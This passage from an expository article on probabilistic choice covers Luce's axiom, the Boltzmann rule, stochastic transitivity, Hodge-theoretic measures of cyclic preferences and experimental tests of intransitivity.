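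Pitis closes this gap with a stronger assumption. His agent's values come from its preferences between lotteries, which fix the ratios between gaps in value. He then assumes that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the gap between their values, through a single function ψ. Suppose that a is worth d₁ more than b, and b is worth d₂ more than c. Within a menu of all three, the ratios multiply, so

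ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

This is Cauchy's multiplicative equation. It implies, for example, that doubling a gap squares the odds. Pitis also requires better actions to have higher probabilities, which leaves only the solutions ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β greater than 0. With only two actions there is no second ratio to multiply, and any increasing rule that treats the two actions symmetrically satisfies the assumption, including the probit. Pitis notes that this applies to pairwise judgements of AI outputs, where his axiom alone doesn't force the Boltzmann form.

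Pitis's theorem also covers the value of a menu. He assumes that the probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without that action. Together with the other axioms, this makes a menu worth (1/β) ln Σ exp(β q), where q is the value of each action. With β = 1, a menu of two actions worth 5 each is worth 5.69. Ordinary expected utility would value the menu at 5, so the agent places a value of 0.69 on being able to choose. Pitis acknowledges that the assumption is strong and treats the bonus as a design decision. An agent can follow the Boltzmann rule without this bonus.

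Luce's axiom can hold at every level of noise even if the scores differ arbitrarily from one level to the next. To rule this out, *Axiomatic Tests for the Boltzmann Distribution* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the odds at β₁ + β₂ equal the odds at β₁ times the odds at β₂, up to a bounded error. With further conditions, including continuity, the paper proves that the error must be zero and that the same scores apply at every β. An experimenter who controls the noise can test the assumption about the odds directly.

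### Noise that produces log-odds

Luce's axiom also follows from a random utility model with a particular kind of noise, a result Yellott credits to Holman and Marley. We can picture the choice as a race in which each option x has an exponentially distributed finishing time with rate exp(u(x)), so higher-scoring options tend to finish sooner. The probability that a finishes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. Taking minus the logarithm of each time turns the shortest time into the largest number. This number equals u(x) plus noise that has the same Gumbel distribution (also called extreme-value or double exponential) for every option. A chooser who takes the option with the highest noisy score therefore follows the Boltzmann rule on menus of every size.

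When there are only two options, only the difference between their noise terms matters. In 1957 Adams and Messick proved that a model with independent noise of this kind gives the Bradley-Terry model if and only if that difference has a logistic distribution. Two independent Gumbel terms have a logistic difference, but Yellott shows that other noise distributions do too, so we can't tell from pairwise choices alone that the noise is Gumbel. Yellott also proves that if the model must satisfy Luce's axiom on menus of three, the noise must be Gumbel.

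Thompson and Singh suggested in 1967 where such noise might come from. Suppose looking at an option produces many small random stimuli. If the overall impression is their average, the noise is approximately normal, which gives Thurstone's model. If the impression is the strongest stimulus, the noise is approximately Gumbel for many common kinds of stimuli, which gives the Boltzmann rule. The choice between probit and logit then depends on how a mind combines stimuli, and pairwise frequencies barely distinguish the two models.

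Yellott found another way to single out Gumbel noise. Suppose one menu offers a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and a larger menu offers k identical copies of each. The probability of choosing coffee should be the same for both menus. This condition is weaker than Luce's axiom, but in a model with independent noise it holds for every k only if the noise is Gumbel. With k copies, each drink gets k draws of noise, and only the highest matters. The highest of k Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw shifted up by a constant, and the constant is the same for all three drinks. The highest of k normal draws varies less than a single draw, so copying makes the favourite drink more likely to be chosen.

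### Unrelated decisions

Sandomirskiy and Tamuz derive the Boltzmann rule without assuming Luce's axiom. They consider pairs of unrelated decisions, such as which shirt to wear and which cereal to eat. We can describe these as two separate choices or as a single choice among all shirt-cereal combinations, where the value of each combination is the shirt's value plus the cereal's. They assume that both descriptions give the same probabilities. Under mild extra conditions, they prove that only multinomial logit with the same β for all decisions satisfies this assumption.

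For example, suppose that each morning someone chooses between two shirts and between two cereals, and picks the worse shirt 1% of the time and the worse cereal 1% of the time. If the choices are independent, the person picks both worse options on one morning in 10,000. The Boltzmann rule gives the same figure for a single choice among the four combinations, because their strengths are in the ratio 9,801 : 99 : 99 : 1, and these numbers add up to 10,000. In Thurstone's model, the combination of both worse options can win only if it beats the combination of both better ones. The gap between those two combinations is twice the gap within each decision, so this happens at most about once in 600,000 mornings.

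This argument requires menus of four or more options, but it places no condition on how related options compete. Sandomirskiy and Tamuz accept that people satisfy the assumption only approximately, for instance because they may use one choice to hedge another. They also prove that a rule that nearly satisfies it must be close to multinomial logit.

### A stochastic Weak Axiom

Luce called his axiom a "canon of probabilistic rationality". *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) makes this description precise by linking the axiom to the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, a consistency condition from the theory of exact choice. An option is choosable from a menu if the chooser takes it with positive probability. If we shrink a menu but keep at least one choosable option, the Weak Axiom requires the choosable options on the smaller menu to be exactly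 the remaining options that were choosable on the larger one.

Luce's axiom holds if and only if the options that have a positive probability of being chosen satisfy the Weak Axiom, and those that remain when the menu shrinks keep the same odds against each other. The chooser then acts as if it found the best options according to a fixed preference and broke ties between them at random, with the same odds in every menu.

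Suppose a person chooses among coffee, tea, cocoa and water with probabilities 60%, 20%, 20% and 0%. If cocoa runs out, the Weak Axiom rules out a switch to water. Consistent tie-breaking requires the person to choose coffee 75% of the time and tea 25%, which keeps the odds of coffee against tea at 3 to 1.

The result gives limited support to the Boltzmann rule itself. Because the rule gives every option a positive probability on every menu, the Weak Axiom holds automatically, and the fixed preference is indifference between all options. Only the requirement of proportional growth distinguishes a Boltzmann chooser from other noisy choosers, and the best-known objection to Luce's axiom applies to that requirement.

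### The red bus and the blue bus

Gerard Debreu raised the objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book. His example used a Debussy quartet and two performances of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors, but later authors usually use buses. A commuter takes a car half the time and a red bus half the time. The bus company adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour, and the commuter is equally likely to take either bus when choosing only between the two. Luce's axiom requires the odds between each pair of options to stay at 1 to 1, so the car's share must fall from 1/2 to 1/3. We would expect the car to keep its half and each bus to get a quarter.

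In a larger example from Pitis, a language model chooses among 11 equally good responses, 10 of which are paraphrases of each other. The Boltzmann rule gives the paraphrases about 91% of the probability and the one distinct response about 9%. Near-copies cause a similar problem when a modeller infers values from demonstrated behaviour.

Switching to the probit doesn't help. If three options have equal scores and independent noise from the same distribution, each is chosen a third of the time by symmetry, whatever that distribution is. The mistake is to give the two buses independent noise, as if the commuter's mood towards one were unrelated to their mood towards the other. Yellott's drinks example avoids the problem only because every drink has the same number of copies.

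The example is consistent with additivity over pairs, because all three pairwise probabilities are 50% and so all three log-odds are zero. The step from pairs to a menu of three fails, but Good's argument and the argument from win totals don't use that step, so the objection doesn't affect them. It does undermine Luce's argument and the first half of Pitis's theorem when some of the options are similar. It also applies to Sandomirskiy and Tamuz's assumption, since they show that any rule that violates Luce's axiom must treat some combination of unrelated decisions differently from the separate decisions.

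The usual reply is to group similar options. In the nested logit model, which McFadden introduced in 1978, the chooser first picks a group and then an option within it, with a separate sharpness parameter for each step. In Pitis's formulation, a group with values q and inner sharpness β has the value (1/β) ln Σ exp(β q), and the chooser picks among groups by the Boltzmann rule with sharpness μ. If μ equals β, this is the ordinary Boltzmann rule. If μ = 1 and β = 3, the car is chosen 44% of the time and each bus 28%. As β grows, the shares approach 50%, 25% and 25%. In the example with 11 responses, the same μ and β raise the probability of the distinct response from 9% to 32%.

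Nesting breaks additivity over pairs when the two buses have different scores. Suppose an express bus scores one point more than a slow bus, and the slow bus scores the same as the car. With μ = 1 and β = 3, the commuter takes the express over the slow bus with odds of about 20 to 1, and the slow bus over the car with odds of 1 to 1. Additivity would require odds of about 20 to 1 for the express over the car, but the nested model gives only 2.7 to 1. The same thing happens in a random utility model in which the two buses share most of their noise, because the shared part cancels and the commuter nearly always picks the bus with the slightly higher score. Additivity over pairs can therefore fail even when the chooser has a fixed score for every option, because some pairs are easier to compare than others.

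## How do violations show up, and how are they measured?

A chooser can violate logit additivity slightly, by taking a over c more or less often than the other two pairs imply, or so badly that the three options form a cycle. Psychologists and economists grade these violations with three weaker conditions: strong, moderate and weak stochastic transitivity. Each applies when a chooser takes a over b and b over c at least half the time, and sets a minimum for p(a,c). The last column of the table gives this minimum for a chooser who takes a over b 75% of the time and b over c two thirds of the time.

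| Condition | Requirement | p(a,c) in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Logit additivity | L(a,c) = L(a,b) + L(b,c) | exactly 85.7% |
| Strong | at least the larger of p(a,b) and p(b,c) | at least 75% |
| Moderate | at least the smaller of p(a,b) and p(b,c) | at least 66.7% |
| Weak | at least one half | at least 50% |

Each condition implies the one below it. Since p(a,b) and p(b,c) are at least one half, L(a,b) and L(b,c) are nonnegative, so their sum is at least as large as either. By additivity, this sum equals L(a,c), and log-odds rise with probability, so p(a,c) is at least the larger of p(a,b) and p(b,c), which is the strong condition. The strong condition implies the moderate one because the larger of two numbers is at least the smaller. The moderate condition implies the weak one because the smaller of the two probabilities is at least one half.

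None of these implications works in reverse. In the example, a p(a,c) of 80% satisfies the strong condition but not additivity, 70% satisfies only the moderate and weak ones, and 55% only the weak one. At 45%, the chooser picks a over b, b over c, and c over a more often than not.

### Which models satisfy which condition

If each option has a fixed score plus independent noise from the same distribution, as in Thurstone's Case V, then p(a,b) depends only on the score gap and rises with it. When a scores at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, the gap between a and c is at least as large as each of the other two gaps, so strong stochastic transitivity holds.

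The strong condition also holds in some models where the gap alone does not determine the probability. In 1969 Tversky and Russo proved that it is equivalent to simple scalability, meaning that p(a,b) is some function of the two scores that rises with u(a) and falls with u(b). The difference appears only with four options, where models based on the gap alone must meet a requirement that the strong condition does not impose. In those models, a chooser who takes a over b at least as often as c over d must also take a over c at least as often as b over d, because both statements amount to u(a) + u(d) ≥ u(b) + u(c).

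In all these models, the scores alone determine how hard a comparison is. An example that Luce and Suppes credit to L. J. Savage shows why that can be wrong. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner then brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except that it has a bell. The child would choose the bicycle with the bell over the plain one every time, so the strong condition requires the child to choose it over the pony every time too, but we would expect the child to still hesitate between the pony and the bicycle with the bell.

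He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, study a model that Halff proposed in 1976 for such cases:

p(a,b) = F( (u(a) − u(b)) / d(a,b) )

where F is a rising curve with F(−x) = 1 − F(x), and d(a,b) is a distance that measures how different the two options are. The same score gap produces noisier choices when the options are further apart. Distances must be the same in both directions, be zero only between an option and itself, and satisfy the triangle inequality, d(a,c) ≤ d(a,b) + d(b,c).

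The moderate condition follows from the triangle inequality. Write g₁ and g₂ for the score gaps from a to b and from b to c, and d₁ and d₂ for the corresponding distances. Then

(g₁ + g₂) / d(a,c) ≥ (g₁ + g₂) / (d₁ + d₂)

The right side is an average of g₁/d₁ and g₂/d₂, weighted by distance, so it is at least the smaller of the two. Since F is increasing, p(a,c) is at least the smaller of p(a,b) and p(b,c).

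He and Natenzon also prove the converse: for any finite set of options, choice probabilities that satisfy the moderate condition fit the model for some scores, distances and F. They use each option's place in the majority order as its score. They make the distances almost proportional to the gaps between these places, with small additions for pairs where the choice is less decisive. For three options in order, the triangle inequality is then close to an equality, and the moderate condition is exactly what keeps the small additions from violating it. Without the triangle inequality, the same formula fits any probabilities that satisfy the weak condition.

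Their version of the moderate condition is slightly stricter than the one in the table. It requires p(a,c) to exceed the smaller of the other two probabilities unless all three are equal. The two versions differ only in an exact tie, which no finite dataset can establish.

Several familiar models belong to this class. In nested logit, the distance is smaller within a group than between groups, so the commuter who almost always takes the express bus over the slow one is much less decisive between the express bus and the car. In Thurstone's general model, the distance is the standard deviation of the difference between the two noise terms. In Tversky's elimination by aspects, the chooser randomly picks a feature that only one of the two options has, favoring more important features, and takes the option that has it. The distance is the total importance of the features that the options do not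 share.

The scores and distances in the model are not unique, but the choices determine some comparisons between distances. If p(a,b) > p(a,c) > p(b,c) ≥ 1/2, then a must be closer to b than to c, because the score gap between a and c is at least as large as the gap between a and b, yet the choice is less decisive. For example, Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. Rectangle a was slightly larger than b and c, which had equal areas. The inmates picked a 85% of the time against b, which had a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against c, which had a different shape. If F is the logistic function, the distance from a to c is about 2.4 times the distance from a to b.

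### Wrong magnitudes and cycles

The four conditions differ greatly in how much they rule out. *Is Complexity the Problem?* gives the share of all possible choice probabilities that satisfy each of the three weaker ones, if every pairwise probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1:

| Options | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 9.2% | 37.5% |
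| 5 | 0.002% | 0.5% | 11.7% |

The row for three options is easy to verify. The three majority choices can go eight ways, six of which give an order. Within an order, the strong condition requires the comparison between the top and bottom options to be the most decisive of the three, which happens a third of the time. The moderate condition requires only that it not be the least decisive, which happens two thirds of the time. Additivity has a share of zero for three or more options because it allows only one value of p(a,c).

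The weak condition therefore helps little in predicting choices. If someone chooses a over b 95% of the time, and b over c 95% of the time, the weak condition allows any p(a,c) from 50% upwards. The moderate condition requires at least 95%, and additivity requires 99.7%.

Most failures of the strong condition involve wrong magnitudes rather than cycles. *Is Complexity the Problem?* reanalyses an experiment in which 31 people chose once between every pair of 17 snacks. When the answers are pooled, 41.8% of the 680 triples violate the strong condition, 10.7% violate the moderate one and 4.0% the weak one. In a second dataset, people judged which of two distorted images looked more like the original, and the rates across 22,400 triples are 29.8%, 3.4% and 0.9%. In both datasets, more than nine in ten of the triples that fail the strong condition still have a consistent majority order. Some of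 these failures come from small samples, and because the data pool different people, the group can violate a condition even if no individual does.

The conditions also rank departures from additivity badly, because they only set minimums for p(a,c). In the first example, additivity requires a p(a,c) of 85.7%. A value of 99% satisfies all three conditions, even though the odds are more than 16 times too high. The strong condition is violated at 70%, where the odds are too low by a factor of only about 2.6. To compare failures of additivity, we need to measure how far the odds are off in either direction.

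### The curl

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, borrow such a measure from vector calculus. The curl of three options is the sum of the log-odds round the loop:

curl(a,b,c) = L(a,b) + L(b,c) + L(c,a)

Since L(c,a) = −L(a,c), the curl is zero exactly when additivity holds for the three options. It is positive when the chooser takes a over c less often than additivity predicts, and negative when more often. Starting the loop at a different option doesn't change the curl, and reversing the loop changes only its sign.

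The exponential of the curl is the probability of one cycle divided by the probability of its reverse. These two probabilities are the left and right sides of the product rule. When the curl is 0.69, the first cycle is about twice as likely as its reverse.

| Triple | p(a,b) | p(b,c) | p(a,c) | Additivity predicts | Curl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 85% | 50% | 67% | 85% | 1.03 |
| Frog calls | 63% | 84% | 69% | 90% | 1.39 |
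| Snacks | 84% | 58% | 61% | 88% | 1.53 |
| Lotteries | 95% | 50% | 78% | 95% | 1.68 |
| Cyclic chooser | 67% | 67% | 33% | 80% | 2.08 |

He and Natenzon report the rectangle, frog and lottery figures. The frogs are female túngara frogs choosing among the calls of three males. In the lottery experiment, 21 students chose among money lotteries. Lotteries b and c were tuned so that each student found them equally attractive, and a was better than b in every respect. In the snack triple, a is KitKat, b is M&M's and c is Fruit Snacks. The cyclic chooser is the one from the money pump, and its three probabilities around the loop are all two thirds.

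The first four triples violate the strong condition but satisfy the moderate one, and their majority orders are consistent. The lottery triple has a curl almost as large as the cyclic chooser's, even though the students' majority choices are transitive. A large curl shows that no scores reproduce all three log-odds, but it does not imply a majority cycle.

An older measure, which Kendall and Smith proposed in 1940, counts the cyclic triples in a person's choices between all pairs of options. Jiang and colleagues show that the curl extends this count. If each choice is coded as +1 or −1, the curl of a triple is 3 or −3 when it is cyclic and 1 or −1 when it is not. Counting works well for someone who chooses without noise. But a noisy chooser who satisfies additivity also produces cycles, in up to a quarter of triples on average, so the count doesn't separate noise from violations of additivity.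 The curl of that chooser's log-odds, however, is zero at every level of noise.

But the curl depends on the shape of the noise. In Thurstone's Case V, the curl is only about −0.07 when the probabilities for the first two pairs are 75% and 66.7%. When both are 99%, it is about −4.1, twice the size of the cyclic chooser's. When choices are nearly certain, a large curl can come from the tails of the noise distribution alone.

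### Splitting the log-odds

If the log-odds do not add exactly, we can still look for the scores that fit them best. Jiang and colleagues choose the scores that minimise

Σ w(x,y) ( L(x,y) − (u(x) − u(y)) )²

where the sum runs over all the pairs that people compared and w(x,y) is the number of comparisons of x with y. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so a computer can solve it quickly even for many options. Finding the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual comparisons, the usual alternative, quickly becomes too hard to compute.

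If the data cover every pair with equal weight, the solution is simple. Setting the derivative with respect to u(x) to zero, and fixing the sum of the scores at zero, gives

u(x) = (1/n) Σ L(x,y)

where n is the number of options and the sum runs over all the others. The score is an average of log-odds, much as the Borda score is an average of probabilities.

For the snacks, the log-odds are 1.66 for KitKat over M&M's, 0.32 for M&M's over Fruit Snacks and 0.45 for KitKat over Fruit Snacks. The fitted scores are 0.70 for KitKat, −0.45 for M&M's and −0.26 for Fruit Snacks. What the scores leave unexplained is the cyclic remainder:

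| Pair | Log-odds | Score gap | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| KitKat over M&M's | 1.66 | 1.15 | 0.51 |
| M&M's over Fruit Snacks | 0.32 | −0.19 | 0.51 |
| Fruit Snacks over KitKat | −0.45 | −0.96 | 0.51 |

With three options and equal weights, the remainder for every pair around the loop is a third of the curl. The scores account for the rest of each pair's log-odds.

The fit puts Fruit Snacks above M&M's, although 58% of people chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks. M&M's lost so heavily to KitKat that this outweighs their narrow win over Fruit Snacks. Maximum-likelihood fitting, the more common method, gives the same order, because Fruit Snacks won 25 of their 62 comparisons and M&M's won 23. The direct comparison favors M&M's and the comparisons through KitKat favor Fruit Snacks, so any single set of scores has to contradict one of them, even when it is fitted correctly.

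The score gaps and the remainder are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the sum of squares of the log-odds. For the snacks, the score gaps account for 74% of the total and the remainder for 26%. For the cyclic chooser, whose fitted scores are all equal, the shares are 0% and 100%. Jiang and colleagues use the size of the remainder to judge how reliable the ranking is. A small remainder means that the scores describe the comparisons well, while a large one means that no ranking does.

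An example in Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, relates the size of the remainder to the levels of transitivity. Their paper mainly concerns real-valued comparisons, but the algebra is the same for log-odds. Suppose that a, b and c have evenly spaced scores, with a gap of α between neighbours, and add a cyclic remainder of β to each pair round the loop from a to b to c and back to a. The log-odds are then

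L(a,b) = α + β, L(b,c) = α + β, L(a,c) = 2α − β

Any nonzero β breaks additivity. Strong stochastic transitivity fails only when β is more than half of α, and weak stochastic transitivity fails only when β is more than twice α. If α, the gap between neighbours, is 1, the curl (3β) can therefore reach 6 before a majority cycle appears.

The direction of the remainder also matters. If β is negative, it strengthens the comparison between a and c and weakens the other two. The strong condition still holds, and none of the three conditions is violated, until the remainder exceeds α in size. Both weakened comparisons then reverse, and the three options form a cycle.

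With more options, most dimensions of the log-odds can hold violations of additivity. The 17 snacks form 136 pairs, so their log-odds have 136 dimensions. Differences between the snacks' scores account for only 16 of these, and the other 120 belong to the cyclic part. A complete check of additivity among n options takes (n−1)(n−2)/2 equations, which is 120 for the snacks.

Each pair of snacks belongs to 15 of the 680 triples, so if one log-odds is off by 1.7, all 15 curls change by 1.7, while the fitted scores of the two snacks change by only 0.1 each. The triples are therefore not independent evidence, and counting the violated ones can make one unusual comparison look like widespread inconsistency.

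Overlap also makes it hard to say which triples are responsible, since for any fourth option s, curl(a,b,c) equals curl(s,a,b) + curl(s,b,c) + curl(s,c,a). Singh and Davidov build the cyclic part from as few three-option loops as possible. They show that this smallest set of loops is sometimes not unique, although this requires the sizes of overlapping loops to cancel exactly.

### Loops that no triangle reveals

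If people never compare some of the pairs, additivity can fail even when every curl is zero. The earlier loop of four pairs contains no complete triple, so it has no curl to calculate. If the odds are 2 to 1 for a over b, b over c, c over d and d over a, the four log-odds add up to 2.77 instead of zero. The fitted scores are all equal by symmetry, so the entire pattern is remainder.

Jiang and colleagues call a remainder of this kind harmonic. Their general result, the Hodge decomposition, splits any set of log-odds into three mutually orthogonal parts: the score gaps, a part made of loops around triangles, and a harmonic part that has zero curl on every triangle but does not sum to zero around some longer loop. They give an example with six options in which every triangle is consistent but the loop through all six is not.

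"Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory" suggests reading the triangle part as local inconsistency and the harmonic part as global inconsistency. If gourmets cannot agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first, the triangle part should be large and the harmonic part small. The ranking is then reliable between the groups but not within them.

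The harmonic part should be interpreted with caution because it depends on which pairs people compared. If people in the four-option example also compare a with c, there are two complete triples, and their curls add up to the original 2.77 because L(a,c) and L(c,a) cancel. The harmonic part then disappears, even though preferences haven't changed. It is always zero when people compare every pair. A nonzero harmonic part shows that the scores fit badly and that further comparisons could locate the problem.

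### Sampling error

An experimenter never observes a choice probability, only the share of some number of choices. If a chooser takes a over b with probability p in each of m independent choices, the observed share has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/m). A small change in p changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1−p)) times as much, so the standard error of the log-odds is approximately

1 / √( m p(1−p) )

| p(a,b) | Standard error of the share, m = 100 | Standard error of L(a,b), m = 100 | Choices needed for a standard error of 0.1 in L(a,b) |
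|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 0.20 | 400 |
| 75% | 4.3 points | 0.23 | 533 |
| 90% | 3.0 points | 0.33 | 1,111 |
| 99% | 1.0 point | 1.01 | 10,101 |

As choices become more certain, the estimated share becomes more precise but the estimated log-odds become less precise. The formula also becomes unreliable. If people choose one option 99% of the time, more than a third of samples of 100 choices will not include the other option at all, and the estimated log-odds are then infinite. Analysts often avoid this by adding a small number to both counts, but the result depends on that number. If all 31 people in the snack experiment had taken KitKat, adding half a choice to each count would give log-odds of 4.1, and adding a whole choice would give 3.5.

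Careless answers also distort the curl more when choices are nearly certain. Suppose an additive chooser takes a over b and b over c 97% of the time each, and therefore a over c 99.9% of the time. If the chooser stops paying attention 2% of the time and tosses a coin instead, the three probabilities become 96.1%, 96.1% and 98.9%. The curl rises from zero to about 1.9, more than for the snacks. Collecting more data would not shrink this bias and would make the false violation look more convincing.

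If the three shares come from independent choices, the squared standard error of the curl is the sum of the squared standard errors of the three log-odds. For example, a chooser might have odds of 3 to 1 for a over b, 2 to 1 for b over c and 4 to 1 for a over c, where additivity requires 6 to 1. The curl is then 0.41, and about 390 choices per pair are needed for the curl to be twice its standard error. Experiments rarely collect that many without pooling choices from different people.

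For the snacks, the same calculation gives a standard error of 0.71, so the curl of 1.53 is a little over two standard errors from zero. But the three shares are not independent, because the same 31 people answered all three questions. Someone with a consistent ranking who chooses KitKat over M&M's and M&M's over Fruit Snacks cannot also choose Fruit Snacks over KitKat, so the errors in the three log-odds partly cancel. *Is Complexity the Problem?* gives a mix of four rankings that reproduces the three shares, and if people held those rankings, the standard error would be about 0.49. Resampling people, keeping each person's answers together, accounts for this dependence without assuming a particular mix of rankings.

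A second problem is that the snack triple was picked from 680 as an illustration, which makes the result look stronger than it is. Even if additivity held everywhere, about 34 of the 680 triples would have a curl significantly different from zero at the 5% level. A single test of all the options together avoids this problem. It divides each squared remainder by the squared standard error of its log-odds and adds up the results. If the data cover every pair, the choices are independent and the scores minimise this total, then under additivity the total approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (n−1)(n−2)/2 degrees of freedom. Singh and Davidov published lack-of-fit tests in 2026 for the corresponding model of real-valued comparisons.

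### Tests that allow for differences between people

A chi-squared test of pooled answers can reject additivity simply because people differ. *Is Complexity the Problem?* develops a test of a weaker hypothesis, that the group's choice probabilities are a weighted average over people who each satisfy the strong condition. For three options, this is true if and only if

1 ≤ p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) ≤ 2

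The sum is 1.81 for the snacks, so differences in taste could explain their curl. It is exactly 2, the upper limit, for the cyclic chooser's probabilities.

The test measures the distance between the observed shares and the nearest probabilities that satisfy the hypothesis. It is hard to decide how large a distance chance could produce, because the set of probabilities that satisfy the hypothesis has edges and corners where the behaviour of the distance changes abruptly. The standard bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate the error, is therefore not valid, so the paper uses a modified version that stays valid at the edges.

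In simulations with 100 people who each answered ten questions, the test wrongly rejected groups on the edge of the region about 5% of the time, as intended. When the true probabilities around the loop were all 71%, for a sum of 2.13, it rejected 76% of the time with 100 people and 95% with 200. When people repeated their first answer whenever a question came up again, the rejection rates fell to 59% and 84%.

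A rejection rules out additivity as a rule that everyone in the group follows. Failing to reject gives additivity little support, because the hypothesis also covers people whose log-odds do not add and groups whose pooled curl is large. The test also does not settle whether a single person satisfies the strong, moderate or weak condition. The paper describes a uniformly valid test for that as an open problem.

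Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, estimate the departure from additivity instead of only testing for it. In their model, the log-odds for each pair are the sum of a score gap, a cyclic part and the effect of any known features of the pairing. Without further assumptions, the model would have enough parameters to match every observed share exactly, including the noise. They therefore give the cyclic part a horseshoe prior, a probability distribution that pulls small values strongly towards zero and leaves large ones almost unchanged. When the data contain little evidence of cycles, the estimates therefore stay close to the Bradley–Terry model.

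The method produces many sets of choice probabilities that are plausible given the data. The estimated probability that the strong, moderate or weak condition holds is the proportion of these sets that satisfy it. These estimates replace a series of separate yes-or-no tests. Okahara and colleagues report that in simulations the model recovered the score and cyclic parts accurately, and that its uncertainty intervals contained the true values about as often as they should. They also applied it to two animal dominance datasets.

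This method gives exact additivity a probability of zero, because under a continuous prior the cyclic part is never exactly zero. An analyst can instead estimate the probability that every curl is below a chosen limit in absolute value. A limit of 0.2, for example, keeps the odds for each pair within about 22% of the odds implied by the other two pairs in its triple. The model also treats repeated choices from a pair as independent draws with one fixed probability, so if the data pool people with different tastes, the cyclic part describes the group and not its members. For pairs that nobody compared, the estimates depend heavily on the prior.

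## Do people's choices obey logit additivity?

Groups of people often violate logit additivity, and individuals seem to violate it too when some pairs of options are harder to compare than others. There is much less evidence that one person's majority choices form a cycle, although researchers have looked for this violation most. Experiments usually test weak stochastic transitivity rather than additivity, so they can miss violations that don't produce a cycle.

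### Tversky's gambles

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky wanted to show that people can be consistently and predictably intransitive. He used five gambles in which a better chance of winning came with a smaller prize. The table shows the gambles from a 2011 replication. *Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, kept Tversky's probabilities and converted his prizes to 2007 dollars.

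| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $28.00 | $8.17 |
| b | 8/24 | $26.60 | $8.87 |
| c | 9/24 | $25.20 | $9.45 |
| d | 10/24 | $23.80 | $9.92 |
| e | 11/24 | $22.40 | $10.27 |

Participants saw the chance of winning as a slice of a wheel. The slices for neighbouring gambles differed by only 15 degrees, which is easy to overlook, but the slices for a and e differed by 60 degrees.

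Tversky suggested that people compare such gambles one attribute at a time, by a rule called a lexicographic semiorder. They take the larger prize when the chances of winning look about the same, and the better chance when the chances clearly differ. Someone who follows this rule takes a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, each time for the larger prize, but takes e over a for the better chance.

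Each participant chose 20 times between the gambles in each of the ten pairs, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Tversky started with 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to intransitivity in a screening task. We therefore can't use the results to estimate how common intransitivity is, only to test whether it occurs.

*Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2023) pools these eight people with the 18 from the replication. Of the 26, 14 have majority choices that violate weak stochastic transitivity, and 18 violate the moderate condition. But these counts are not adjusted for sampling error, which is large with 20 choices per pair. Someone who tossed a fair coin for every choice would satisfy additivity, but in an experiment of this size their observed majority choices would form a consistent order less than one time in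 eight.

In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found that only one of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity in Tversky's data was statistically significant. Tversky had used a standard likelihood-ratio test. Neither that test nor the standard bootstrap is valid at the edges of the region that weak stochastic transitivity permits. In 2005 Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson reached the opposite conclusion with a Bayesian comparison of several models, in which Tversky's account did best.

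Later experiments have also provided little support for the attribute-by-attribute rule. Birnbaum (2010) ran three new tests of lexicographic semiorders and found few people whose choices fit any version.

### A ranking that changes

Regenwetter and colleagues argue that even a genuine majority cycle would not show that a person has intransitive preferences. In their example, a student regularly meets his advisor and lets her choose between two of three places on campus. She takes the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each in 20 of 30 cases. She always takes the place closer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of the three days, so her ranking is transitive every day but changes from day to day.

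Their mixture model describes such a person. At each choice the person has some complete ranking and follows it without error, and p(a,b) is the total probability of the rankings that put a above b. The model places no restriction on how likely each ranking is, but it still limits the choice probabilities. Any ranking that puts a above b and b above c also puts a above c. At least one of the first two conditions fails with probability at most p(b,a) + p(c,b), so

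p(a,c) ≥ p(a,b) + p(b,c) − 1

This is a triangle inequality, equivalent to p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) ≤ 2, the upper limit in the earlier test for differences between people.

Suppose a second advisor chooses the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. Her choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but they don't fit the mixture model, which requires the last figure to be at least 80%. The first advisor's choices fit the model even though they violate weak stochastic transitivity.

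With up to five options, choice probabilities fit the mixture model if and only if they satisfy all the triangle inequalities. For five options, there are 20 of these inequalities. According to *Is Complexity the Problem?*, 4.8% of all possible choice probabilities satisfy them, compared with 11.7% for weak stochastic transitivity.

Every Boltzmann chooser satisfies the triangle inequalities, because the Boltzmann rule is a random utility model in which each draw of the noise produces a ranking. Conversely, someone with a fixed ranking is the limit of a Boltzmann chooser as β grows. Apart from limiting cases, mixtures of rankings and mixtures of Boltzmann choosers therefore produce the same pairwise probabilities. Testing the triangle inequalities checks whether a person could be switching between several sets of scores, whereas additivity requires a single set.

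In Tversky's data, six of the eight participants violated at least one triangle inequality, but only one did so significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 datasets that pooled choices from different people. Twelve fell outside the permitted region, four of them significantly. Four is no more than we would expect by chance from tests at the 5% level.

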